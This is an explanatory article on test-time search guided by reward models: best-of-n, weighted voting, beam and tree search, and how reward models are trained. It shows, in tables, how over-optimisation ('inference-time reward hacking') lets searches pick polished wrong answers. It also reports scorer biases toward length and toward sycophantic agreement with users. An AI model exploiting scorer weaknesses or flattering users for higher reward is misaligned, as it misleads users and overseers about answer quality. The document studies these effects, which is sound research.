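# Reward models as guides for search over candidate solutions, and over-optimisation against them

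## Searching for a good answer with an imperfect scorer

A large language model samples each piece of text from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Developers can use this variation by generating many answers and returning the one that looks best. This is called test-time scaling or inference-time scaling, because it uses extra computation to answer the question and leaves the model unchanged.

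A system of this kind needs a *generator*, the language model that proposes answers, and a *scorer*, which gives each answer a number. Each proposed answer, finished or partial, is a *candidate*, and a selection rule determines which candidates are kept based on their scores. The scorer is usually a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict how good an answer is, for instance from people's choices between pairs of answers. Its predictions contain errors, and a search for the highest score will eventually run into some of them. More searching can then make the returned answers worse, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

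### Finding a right answer and recognising it

If a generator solves a problem in one attempt out of twenty and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 40% for ten attempts, 92% for fifty and over 99% for a hundred. Across a set of problems, the share with at least one right candidate, known as coverage or pass@n, rises more slowly than this formula suggests. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, attribute the shortfall to differences in difficulty, since extra attempts add little on easy problems and nothing on those the generator never solves.

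The gains can still be very large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 candidates per problem from openly available models. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a two-billion-parameter model solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and requests from software projects, another model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

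In both of those cases, a program could test the candidates to find out which ones worked. No such program existed for the word problems in MATH, a third benchmark, so the group tried choosing answers with reward models and with majority voting, which returns the most common answer. As the number of candidates per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, pass@n rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% with the method that gained most. With 10,000 candidates, then, that method returned a wrong answer for more than half of the problems even though a correct one was among the candidates.

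Bay and Yearick call this distance the identifiability gap. They explain that the vote can only return the answer the generator produces most often, so when that answer is wrong, more votes make the wrong result more certain.

The gap has not closed with better models. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the attempts of all systems on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents. At least one attempt succeeded for 98.9% of the tasks. Their method, which uses a language model to score attempts, reached 86.5%. The difference of about twelve points is a generous estimate of how much any single system could gain from better recognition of successful attempts, because no single system produced the whole pool.

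A system can recognise a good candidate from *environmental feedback*, which comes from running, testing or formally checking the candidate, or from a learned score. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of evidence on how to allocate computation, says that a proof checker "can certify a formally specified statement", while a reward model predicts quality. As Bay and Yearick point out, most questions people ask a language model come with no test suite or proof checker. For those, a system has to rely on a learned score or a vote.

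Many systems use tests and a scoring model in turn. The methodology notes to Anthropic's September 2025 model announcement, *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, describe one example. Anthropic had the model make several attempts at each of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, discarded the attempts that broke the project's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This procedure scored 82.0%, compared with an average of 77.2% without the extra attempts. Anthropic reports only one figure for the whole procedure, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the tests and how much from the scores.

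### Best-of-n

The simplest selection rule is *best-of-n*. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, write it out as an algorithm, which amounts to this:

1. Draw n candidates from the generator, independently of one another.
2. Compute the score of each candidate.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score.

Reranking and rejection sampling are other names for the same rule. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the standard version with a learned scorer goes back to Cobbe and colleagues, who had a model write several solutions to a mathematical problem and trained another model to rank them. This simple rule performs well compared with more complex methods. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 beat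 a version trained by reinforcement learning. This may be partly because 64 attempts could visit many more web pages.

Best-of-n sampling needs at least one right candidate among the n, but having one doesn't guarantee success. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) splits the procedure into a generation phase and a selection phase. Selection succeeds only if the best-scoring right candidate outscores every wrong one. If a generator is right one time in twenty, a hundred candidates will include about five right ones and ninety-five wrong ones, and selection fails if even one wrong candidate has a score inflated above those of all the right ones.

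Suppose a coat costs 120 euros after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before. The right answer is 150 euros. A generator produces four candidates, and the scorer rates each between 0 and 1. The last column shows the marks that a careful teacher, whom the system cannot consult, would give.

| Candidate | What it contains | Score | True mark (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140; adds 20 euros to the price | 0.15 | 0 |
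| B | 150; right, but skips a step | 0.62 | 8 |
| C | 150; right, with full working | 0.84 | 10 |
| D | 144; adds 20% of 120, in tidy and confident prose | 0.91 | 2 |

Best-of-4 returns D. The scorer is still useful, since it ranks A last and C above B, as the teacher would. Its one bad mistake is ranking D first, and best-of-n returns only the top-ranked candidate.

### Proxy reward and true reward

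The score in the third column is the *proxy reward*, which the search maximises. The mark in the fourth is the *true reward*, the quality that people want from the answer. The system needs a scorer because it has no access to the true reward while it is answering. OpenAI gives helpfulness and factual accuracy as typical true objectives. Measuring either requires a person to check each answer carefully, which is slow and expensive, so the company trains a model to predict the person's verdict and optimises the prediction. OpenAI adds that even people's verdicts can miss what matters. A reward model trained on them then has those faults as well as its own prediction errors.

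Goodhart's law is a general warning about such substitutes: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, said that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of a course on training with human feedback, credits the popular wording to a 1996 text by Hoskin. In the coat example, the regularity is that well-explained solutions tend to be right. This holds for most of what the generator writes, but fails for the candidate that the search picks for its polished explanation.

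### How far selection moves the output

To study the effects of searching harder, researchers need a measure of how strongly a search optimises. The number of candidates works only for methods that draw a fixed number. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), which compares the probability distribution of the generator's own answers with that of the system's answers after selection. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one, averaged over the answers that the system now gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

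If the system returns a single unselected draw, the two distributions are the same and the divergence is zero. If the generator answers 144 to the coat question one time in ten, and the system gives that answer six times in ten after selection, the divergence is 0.75 nats, counting only "144" and "anything else" as outcomes. OpenAI illustrates the scale another way, with a system that keeps drawing until an answer falls into some chosen set and then returns that answer. The divergence is then the negative logarithm of the chance that one draw falls into the set: 0.7 nats if half of all draws qualify, 4.6 if one in a hundred does, and 6.9 if one in a thousand does.

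The KL divergence measures how far the answers have shifted, but not in which direction. In the example, a shift towards 144, a wrong answer, counts just as much as a shift towards 150 would. The measure works well within one method of search or training, but poorly for comparing different methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using it to compare the two. In reinforcement learning, developers also subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the trained model near its starting point, because a model that drifts far may exploit weaknesses of the reward model (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

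### Over-optimisation

The four candidates from the coat example can also show how the two rewards change as n grows. The method, which OpenAI uses on real data, is to apply best-of-n to every possible group of n candidates and average the results.

| n | Average score of the chosen candidate | Average true mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 2.0 |

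Going from one candidate to two improves the answers, because the choice weeds out A. After that, larger groups mostly make D more likely to appear, and D wins whenever it is present. The average score keeps rising down the table, so someone who saw only the scores could not tell that the answers get worse after n = 2.

Gao and colleagues gave the standard description of over-optimisation by plotting the proxy and true rewards against the KL divergence. The two curves start from the same point and at first rise together, though the true reward rises less steeply. The true reward then flattens, peaks and declines, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Over-optimisation is the stretch past the peak, where further search raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

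Khalaf and colleagues turn this picture into a definition for search at the time of answering. Suppose a method has one setting, such as n, and raising it always increases both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence. *Inference-time reward hacking*, their name for over-optimisation, occurs if the average true reward is lower at every setting above some value than at that value. They call the largest such value the hacking threshold. It is the best place to stop, but it can't be found from the scores alone.

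Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from *overfitting*. An overfitted model does well on the examples it learned from but badly on new examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, the proxy reward goes up on new problems too, but it measures something other than what people want.

The rise and fall is only one of four shapes that Khalaf and colleagues list. The true reward may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall first and recover later. Yano and colleagues find the same four shapes for problems whose answers are either right or wrong. They show that going from one candidate to two improves accuracy exactly when a randomly drawn right candidate outscores a randomly drawn wrong one more than half of the time. For very large n, accuracy depends on whether right or wrong candidates dominate among the very highest scores. A test of how often a scorer ranks a pair correctly therefore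 predicts only how the curve begins.

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), which studies systems that have both a reward model and an exact check, defines for each problem the probability that a candidate with a given score is correct. If this probability never falls as the score rises, drawing more candidates cannot make best-of-n less accurate, because a larger n never lowers the winning score, and a candidate with a higher score is at least as likely to be correct. Accuracy can therefore fall as n grows only if the search reaches a range of scores where a higher score means a lower chance of being correct. In the coat example, that range lies between 0.84 and 0.91.

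## How a reward model learns to score a solution

In the coat example, the scorer scored a tidy wrong answer higher than a correct one. Mistakes like this usually come from training. A reward model learns from labelled examples and picks up whatever helps predict the label.

### Learning from pairs of answers

For open-ended questions, most reward models learn from comparisons. Developers collect questions, have language models write two answers to each, and ask a person, or sometimes another model, which answer is better. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In an example they give from the public dataset PRISM, a user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions can change and that it is good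 to check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer.

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Such a model turns a text into a list of numbers (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA), and its last layer uses the list to predict the next word. Developers replace that layer with one that turns the list into a single number, the score.

The *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to the labels. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

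P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer)

Suppose the reward model initially gives the Zuma answer 1.2 and the Ramaphosa answer 0.7. The difference is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the model assigns a probability of 38% to the person's choice, and the loss is 0.97. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, which pushes the Ramaphosa score up and the Zuma score down. If the Ramaphosa score later reaches 2.0 and the Zuma score 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the probability is 82% and the loss is 0.20. The push weakens because its strength equals the probability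 the model assigns to the answer the person did not choose, which has fallen from 62% to 18%.

Adding 10 to both scores would leave their difference, and so the loss, unchanged. The loss would also stay the same if the model scored every answer to one question 10 points higher and every answer to another 5 points lower, because each comparison involves two answers to the same question. An answer that scores 3.0 on a question about tax law is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 2.0 on the South African question. This is harmless for best-of-n, which compares candidates for one question, but this kind of training gives no basis for a rule such as "accept any answer that scores above 2".

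The size of the difference between two answers' scores reflects how reliably people prefer one answer, not how much better that answer is. A small improvement that everyone notices can produce a larger difference than a big one that divides opinion.

### Learning from right and wrong final answers

For problems with known answers, developers can train a reward model without comparisons. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained an *outcome reward model*, which scores a finished solution. They drew up to 100 solutions per problem from the generator and had a program compare each final answer with the known one. They then trained the reward model to predict whether the two matched. Its score r estimates the probability that the solution is right, and the loss is −log r for a right solution and −log(1 − r) for a wrong one. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score,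 r is meaningful on its own, so developers can use it to compare solutions to different problems, as long as the estimates are accurate.

The labels cover only the final answer, though. A fifth solution to the coat problem might claim that 20% is the same as a quarter, add a quarter of 120 to 120 and arrive at 150. The program would mark it as right, and the reward model would learn to score solutions like it highly. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had people examine solutions with correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. A substantial share contained errors in the reasoning, and the share was larger for harder problems.

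### Learning from labelled steps

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, so its training data need a label for each step. Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or, if ambiguous, neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They used labels only up to the first wrong step, and multiplied the step probabilities to score the whole solution.

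Because these labels were expensive, the group chose the solutions that would teach the model most, which were those the current reward model rated highly despite their wrong answers. In a simulation with smaller models, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen ones.

The group tested the result on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates for each. The process reward model picked a right answer for 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. This comparison was not quite fair because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the group repeated it with small models trained on identical solutions, which their large process reward model labelled in place of people. Training on step labels again gave better results.

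Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, labelled solution steps without human annotators. A language model, the *completer*, finishes a partial solution several times, and a program counts how many of the completions reach the known answer. If three out of eight do, the last step of the partial solution gets a "soft" label of 3/8. Its "hard" label is 1, because at least one completion succeeded. With four completions per step, the hard labels agreed with the group's own judgement on 86% of 160 steps. More completions made the hard labels less accurate, probably because the completer sometimes reaches the right answer from a wrong step, and more attempts give it more chances to do so.

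Labels of this kind can err in both directions. *SCAN* (2025) traces the noise to the completer's own mistakes, which can make a sound step look bad. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies the opposite problem with models that reflect on their work. If the completer corrects an earlier mistake, the mistaken step still gets credit. In both cases, the label depends on which model completed the solution.

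Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of labels by training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each. They tested the models on best-of-8 selection across seven sets of problems and on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error with accuracy on those that don't.

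| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Verdicts of a language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on people's labels was by far the best at detecting errors, with less than a third of the data, but it had the lowest best-of-8 accuracy. The differences in the last column are small, and majority voting beat all three models with 66.2%. Still, Zhang and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the reversed order. Best-of-8 accuracy counts only final answers, so a reward model isn't penalised for accepting bad reasoning behind a right answer, and a stricter model may score lower because it rejects such solutions.

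They also tested how well reward models find the error in solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. The model trained with the original Math-Shepherd method found it in 14% of cases on average, and every openly available model from other groups found it in less than half. The group's own final models, which found it in 54% and 58%, were trained only on examples where the error location estimated from completions matched the one a language model identified.

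### A correct step and a promising one

People label a step by judging whether it is correct, while labels from completions estimate how likely the partial solution is to end in a right answer, which researchers call its *value*.

In the coat problem, "120 is a multiple of 8" is correct but useless. A generator that solves the problem one time in twenty will probably succeed about as often after writing it, so the step has a correctness close to 1 and a value of about 0.05. "20% is a quarter" is false, but a generator that goes on to add a quarter of 120 will get 150, so this step has a correctness of 0 and may have a high value.

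A search that chooses which partial solution to continue needs the value, because the value predicts how each one will turn out. Correctness is more useful for checking the reasoning in a finished solution. The two also combine differently into a score for the whole solution. If three steps each have a 0.9 probability of being correct, and their errors are independent, the probability that all three are correct is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the steps instead have values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the last value already takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying the three would give about 0.32 and count the same uncertainty several times.

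Zhang and colleagues' experiments confirmed this. The last score selected better solutions than the product or the minimum for models trained on completions, but worse ones for models trained on verdicts from people or a language model. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) avoids having to choose by training on both kinds of label. A large language model judges correctness, and value is estimated separately.

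Even a model that scores each step may in practice assess little more than the final answer. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the openly available process reward models they examined gave their lowest score to the last step, which normally states the answer, in more than 40% of cases. When a search ranks solutions by their lowest step score, such a model works much like an outcome reward model.

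### Writing out a check first

The models described so far compute their scores directly. A *generative verifier* first writes an assessment of the solution, and the score comes from the probability it then gives to a word such as "correct". The simplest version is an existing language model prompted to judge the solution. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models trained for long reasoning and found it unreliable. Changing a few words in the instruction could shift the F1 score by three or four points. Many assessments also contained no usable verdict, because the model had started to solve the problem itself or repeated itself until it ran out of space.

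A small amount of training fixed most of this. The group had a reasoning model write assessments of solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. They then trained verifiers, called ThinkPRM, on these assessments. This took only about 8,000 step labels, while a conventional process reward model built on the same base model used all 712,000. ThinkPRM still found errors more reliably, scoring up to 8 points higher on F1, probably because the base model could already reason about mathematics and writing out a check lets it use that ability.

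A generative verifier can also use more computation on a difficult candidate, for example by writing several checks and averaging the scores. Khalifa and colleagues list three drawbacks. The scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to rank candidates that all seem right. After judging one step wrong, the verifier is more likely to judge later steps wrong too. Each check also takes extra computation, because the verifier typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

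### Using the generator's internal states

Another line of work tries to reduce the computation needed for scoring. While a generator writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called *hidden states*, and earlier research found that these often contain signs of whether the answer is right. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) feeds the hidden states from the end of each reasoning step into a small network that ranks the candidates. This avoids processing the text of each solution a second time. The network has only about 2 million parameters, and it learns from right and wrong final answers, without any step labels from people.

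Li and Zhu compared the hidden-state model with a 55-million-parameter verifier that uses only the text. The hidden-state model did as well or better in 15 of 16 combinations of generator and mathematical benchmark. This is good evidence that the hidden states carry useful information that can be extracted with very little computation. It doesn't show that the method can replace the best process reward models, which have billions of parameters. The method also requires access to the generator's hidden states, which companies that offer their models only as a service don't normally provide.

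### Where the errors come from

A preference label records which answer someone preferred but not why, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out. In the PRISM example, the preferred answer was more accurate, longer and more cautious than the other. The Bradley-Terry loss falls whichever of these features the model learns to reward. More pairs can help to separate the features, but not if they keep occurring together. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the result as compression, in which training reduces many criteria to one number and retains easily detected features such as length, tone and formatting.

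Length is the best-known case. Researchers can measure it by counting characters, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) does, and then check whether longer answers get higher scores. This correlation is not always an error, because longer answers often contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that part of the correlation reflects real quality.

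In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how an answer's length affects whether reward models score correct answers above wrong ones. For school mathematics questions, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (both under 200 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A scorer unaffected by length would place each correct version above the wrong answer equally often. An older reward model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually scored the correct answer higher when it was the long one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

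The same group put an expression of doubt, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", before correct answers. Five reward models' accuracy in choosing these answers over wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. The scores also depended slightly on how closely an answer's style resembled that of particular language models.

Agreement with the user has a stronger effect. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the question. The models then favoured the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. The model that led a widely used ranking at the time did so in 31%.

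Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, found a similar pattern with longer answers. For each question containing a user's false belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing answers had the higher average score.

They also worked out how labellers' bias affects the score, which depends only on pairs with one endorsing and one correcting answer. The log-odds for a pair is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a labeller prefers the endorsing answer to the probability that they prefer the correcting one. With unlimited data, and if the Bradley-Terry model fits people's preferences exactly, the average score difference between endorsing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds across these pairs. If labellers prefer the endorsing answer 60% of the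 time in every pair, the reward model learns to score endorsing answers 0.41 higher than correcting ones.

The average is sensitive to extreme cases. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, labellers prefer the endorsing answer 60% of the time, but in the tenth they prefer it only 1% of the time, perhaps because the belief is dangerous. The average log-odds is then −0.09, so the reward model scores correction slightly higher, even though labellers usually prefer agreement in most pairs.

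Shapira and colleagues suggest that labellers might favour agreement because an answer that supports the user can seem kinder, and because some labellers share the user's mistaken belief. The researchers expect shared beliefs to have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the question also labels the answers, but they have not tested this. Using a language model as the labeller does not necessarily remove this bias. In *From Constitutions to Control*, a model labelled the answers guided by a text that explicitly discourages flattering agreement, and the reward learned from its labels still favoured such agreement.

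Process reward models can also give scores that depend on features unrelated to correctness. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five of them on 4,687 mathematical solutions, using changes that didn't affect whether the steps were correct. Two models' scores depended mainly on a step's position. Two others' scores changed mostly in response to step inflation, which pads a solution without affecting its correctness. A model that was more accurate than another on the unchanged solutions could be less reliable on the changed ones.

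Reward models also make more errors on answers unlike those in their training data. The conventional process reward model that Khalifa and colleagues trained on mathematics did worse than ThinkPRM by 8% on physics questions and by 4.5% on programming problems when selecting among candidates. Errors can also increase within mathematics when a different model writes the solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues found that their automatic labels worked better than PRM800K for scoring solutions from LLaMA models. They attributed this to having four times as much data and to the PRM800K solutions coming from a version of GPT-4, which writes differently.

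Further training of the generator can have the same effect. Wang, Li and colleagues tested their process reward model on 500 problems, with 256 candidates for each. At first it chose a correct solution for 37.3% of the problems, against 35.1% for majority voting. After they improved the generator by reinforcement learning, using a reward model of the same kind, voting was ahead by 42.3% to 41.1%. Voting's lead is about six problems, which is weak evidence by itself, but the reward model had lost its earlier advantage. Wang, Li and colleagues suspect that their reward model was no longer good enough to judge the stronger generator.

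## How scores steer the search

The search procedure determines how many candidates the generator writes, when the reward model scores them and what happens to those with low scores. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of such procedures, distinguishes scores used in search, which guide the work on a single question, from rewards used in reinforcement learning, which change the generator's weights over many questions.

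### Choosing among finished solutions

Best-of-n needs one number per candidate, but a process reward model returns one per step, so developers combine the step scores by a fixed rule. They usually take the lowest score, multiply all the scores, or use only the last one. For the three candidates below, each rule picks a different winner (in bold).

| Candidate | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
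|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | **0.90** | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| F | 0.80, 0.85 | 0.80 | **0.68** | 0.85 |
| G | 0.95, 0.50, 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.46 | **0.97** |

Multiplying step scores favours short solutions, because each extra step multiplies the total by a number below 1. F therefore beats E, even though every step of E scores higher than any step of F. The last-step rule picks G despite its doubtful second step. That makes sense if the scores estimate value, but not if they rate only correctness.

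The choice among these three rules has mattered little. When Lightman and colleagues selected from 1,860 solutions for each of 500 MATH problems, multiplying the step scores gave 78.2% right answers and taking the minimum gave 77.6%, a difference of three problems. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared the rules on 23 sets of mathematical problems, with eight candidates per problem. Using the last step's score gave 72.7%, the minimum 72.2% and the product 72.0%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Adding up the step scores (67.6%) or taking the highest one (68.8%) did clearly worse. A sum grows with every extra step, and with a maximum, one good step can outweigh any number of bad ones.

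*Weighted voting* combines the scores with majority voting:

1. Draw n solutions and score each one.
2. Group the solutions by their final answer.
3. Add up the scores within each group.
4. Return the answer with the highest total.

Weighted voting uses the same amount of compute as best-of-n, because both generate n complete solutions and score each one once. In the coat example, the two solutions that reach 150 have scores of 0.62 and 0.84, which add up to 1.46. Only the polished solution reaches 144, with a score of 0.91, so weighted voting returns the correct answer, 150, whereas best-of-4 returned 144. Weighted voting protects against a single inflated score, but not against a mistake that the generator makes often. Two more solutions with the answer 144 and scores of 0.4 each would bring that answer's total to 1.71, and it would win. The method also requires answers that a program can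 match, which rules out essays and most open-ended questions.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, found that the benefit depends on the reward model. With Skywork-PRM-7B, returning the solution with the best minimum score gave 83.0% on the same 500 problems, and weighted voting with those scores gave 86.6%. Plain majority voting gave 86.8%, so weighting the votes did not help. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the model from Zhang and colleagues whose training labels had passed a second check by a language model, every rule gave between 87.4% and 87.8%. Liu and colleagues think the cleaner labels made this model's high scores more trustworthy, so voting mattered less.

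Lightman and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence that a good scorer can choose answers much better than majority voting. Their process reward model chose more right answers than their outcome reward model or majority voting at every number of candidates up to 1,860, and its lead widened as the number grew. Weighted voting did not noticeably improve on the process reward model. A trigonometry problem, simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, shows how the lead can widen. The generator solved it in about one attempt out of a thousand, so 1,860 attempts would include about two right answers. Those would be unlikely to win a vote, but the reward model ranked a right one first. The researchers picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The benchmark has become much easier for models since 2023. According to Liu and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1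 solved 97.3% of its problems without any search in early 2025.

### Beam search

The procedures so far use the scores only after the generator has finished. *Beam search* uses them while it is still writing. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, ran it as follows, with N partial solutions at each step and M continuations for each one they kept:

1. Generate N versions of the first step.
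2. Score all N partial solutions.
3. Keep the N/M with the highest scores and drop the rest.
4. Generate M continuations of each partial solution that remains, which makes N again, and return to step 2.
5. When the solutions are complete, or after 40 rounds, choose an answer from the N that remain by weighted voting.

With N = 16 and M = 4, each round extends each of 4 partial solutions with 4 continuations, scores the 16 results and keeps 4. For the coat problem, one round might look like this, with the kept continuations in bold.

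| Partial solution so far | Scores of its four continuations |
|---|---|
| P: "Call the old price x." | 0.58, 0.41, 0.35, 0.22 |
| Q: "20% of 120 is 24." | **0.81, 0.77, 0.74, 0.71** |
| R: "The 120 euros are 80% of the old price." | 0.69, 0.63, 0.52, 0.48 |
| S: "A discount of 20% takes off a fifth." | 0.66, 0.55, 0.40, 0.19 |

Q is correct arithmetic, but it could lead the generator to add 24 to 120. R's best continuation might be "so 10% is 15 euros", one line away from the right answer, but R's score is 0.02 too low for the search to keep it. All 16 partial solutions in the next round will begin with Q, and no later score can restore R. The search can now reach 150 only if the generator corrects the mistake in its own text. In best-of-16, the generator would have finished any solution that began with R, and the reward model would have compared it with the other finished solutions.

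Beam search generates about as much text as best-of-N, because it writes N versions of each step. It uses the reward model more, since it scores N partial solutions at every step. It must also wait for each round of scores before generating the next steps, whereas best-of-N can generate all its solutions at the same time.

*Diverse verifier tree search*, a variant of beam search, prevents a single beginning from taking every place by splitting the search into N/M separate groups and running beam search within each. In the table, the search would keep the best continuation in each of the four rows, so R would survive with a score of 0.69.

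*Lookahead search* is meant to improve the scores. Before a step is scored, the generator writes up to k further steps, always choosing the most likely next word. The reward model then scores the end of this continuation, and the original step receives that score. For the coat problem, the continuation would probably reach 144 from Q and 150 from R, giving the reward model much more to judge. Snell and colleagues count this as generating N × (k + 1) solutions, so looking three steps ahead with N = 16 takes as much generation as writing 64 solutions. In their tests on MATH, the better estimates did not make up for the extra writing, and lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods given the same amount of generation.

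### Tree search with backtracking

A search can also keep the partial solutions that it doesn't extend at once, and return to them later. This is *backtracking*. The standard method is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which stores all partial solutions as a tree with the question at the root and repeats four operations:

1. Select: starting from the root, follow promising branches to a partial solution at the edge of the tree.
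2. Expand: generate one or more next steps from there.
3. Evaluate: score the result, either directly or after the generator has completed the solution.
4. Update: adjust the averages and visit counts of every partial solution on the path back to the root.

The search usually selects the branch that maximises v + c√(ln n / (m + 1)), where v is the average score found below the branch, n is the number of visits to its parent, m is the number of visits to the branch itself, and c is a constant. The second term is large for branches with few visits, so the search occasionally tries one whose first score was poor.

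The tree is hard to search because of its size. With 4 continuations per step, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, partial solutions ten steps deep. A search with limited compute tends to use it near the root. According to *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), many tree searches then complete the rest of the solution in a single unguided pass.

Xu and colleagues' method, *Width-Limited Tree Search*, allows at most W partial solutions at each depth:

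1. Find the deepest level that already holds W partial solutions.
2. Among the partial solutions at that level or deeper, pick the one with the highest value, which is the average of its own score and the scores of all steps generated below it. If no level is full, all partial solutions are eligible.
3. Generate one next step and score it.
4. Update the averages on the path back to the root.
5. Repeat until there are N finished solutions, then return the one with the highest score.

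Every level below the deepest full one has room, so each new step is added to a level that isn't full. If solutions have at most D steps, the search therefore generates at most W × D + N steps, which is 144 for W = 8, N = 16 and D = 16.

Suppose such a search, with W = 16, holds the 16 partial solutions from the coat example. It first extends the continuation of Q that scored 0.81. If the new step scores 0.45, the average falls to 0.63, and the search moves to the continuation that scored 0.77. If the next step after each of Q's four continuations scores 0.45, their averages fall to between 0.58 and 0.63. The highest value is then R's 0.69, so the search returns to the path that beam search had permanently dropped.

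The width limit also restricts backtracking. Once a level is full, the search can't extend anything above it, so poor beginnings can fill the available places before there is enough evidence against them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and reduce it with an optional *prefix deletion*. Whenever the search finishes a solution, it deletes the other partial solutions with the same first step, which makes room for different beginnings. Another option stops the search early once two finished solutions agree on the answer, and returns the one with the better score.

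Xu and colleagues tested the full method with three generators, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. A separately trained process reward model scored Llama's steps on three sets of mathematical problems and one set of programming problems. The Qwen3 models evaluated their own steps, writing out their reasoning before each verdict, on harder problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The target for each method was 16 finished solutions.

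| Method | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-14B accuracy | Tokens generated per problem (Qwen3-14B) | Seconds per problem (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 39.6% | 24.9% | 31.5% | – | – |
| Best-of-16 | 54.3% | 30.7% | 38.8% | 36,400 | 1.2 |
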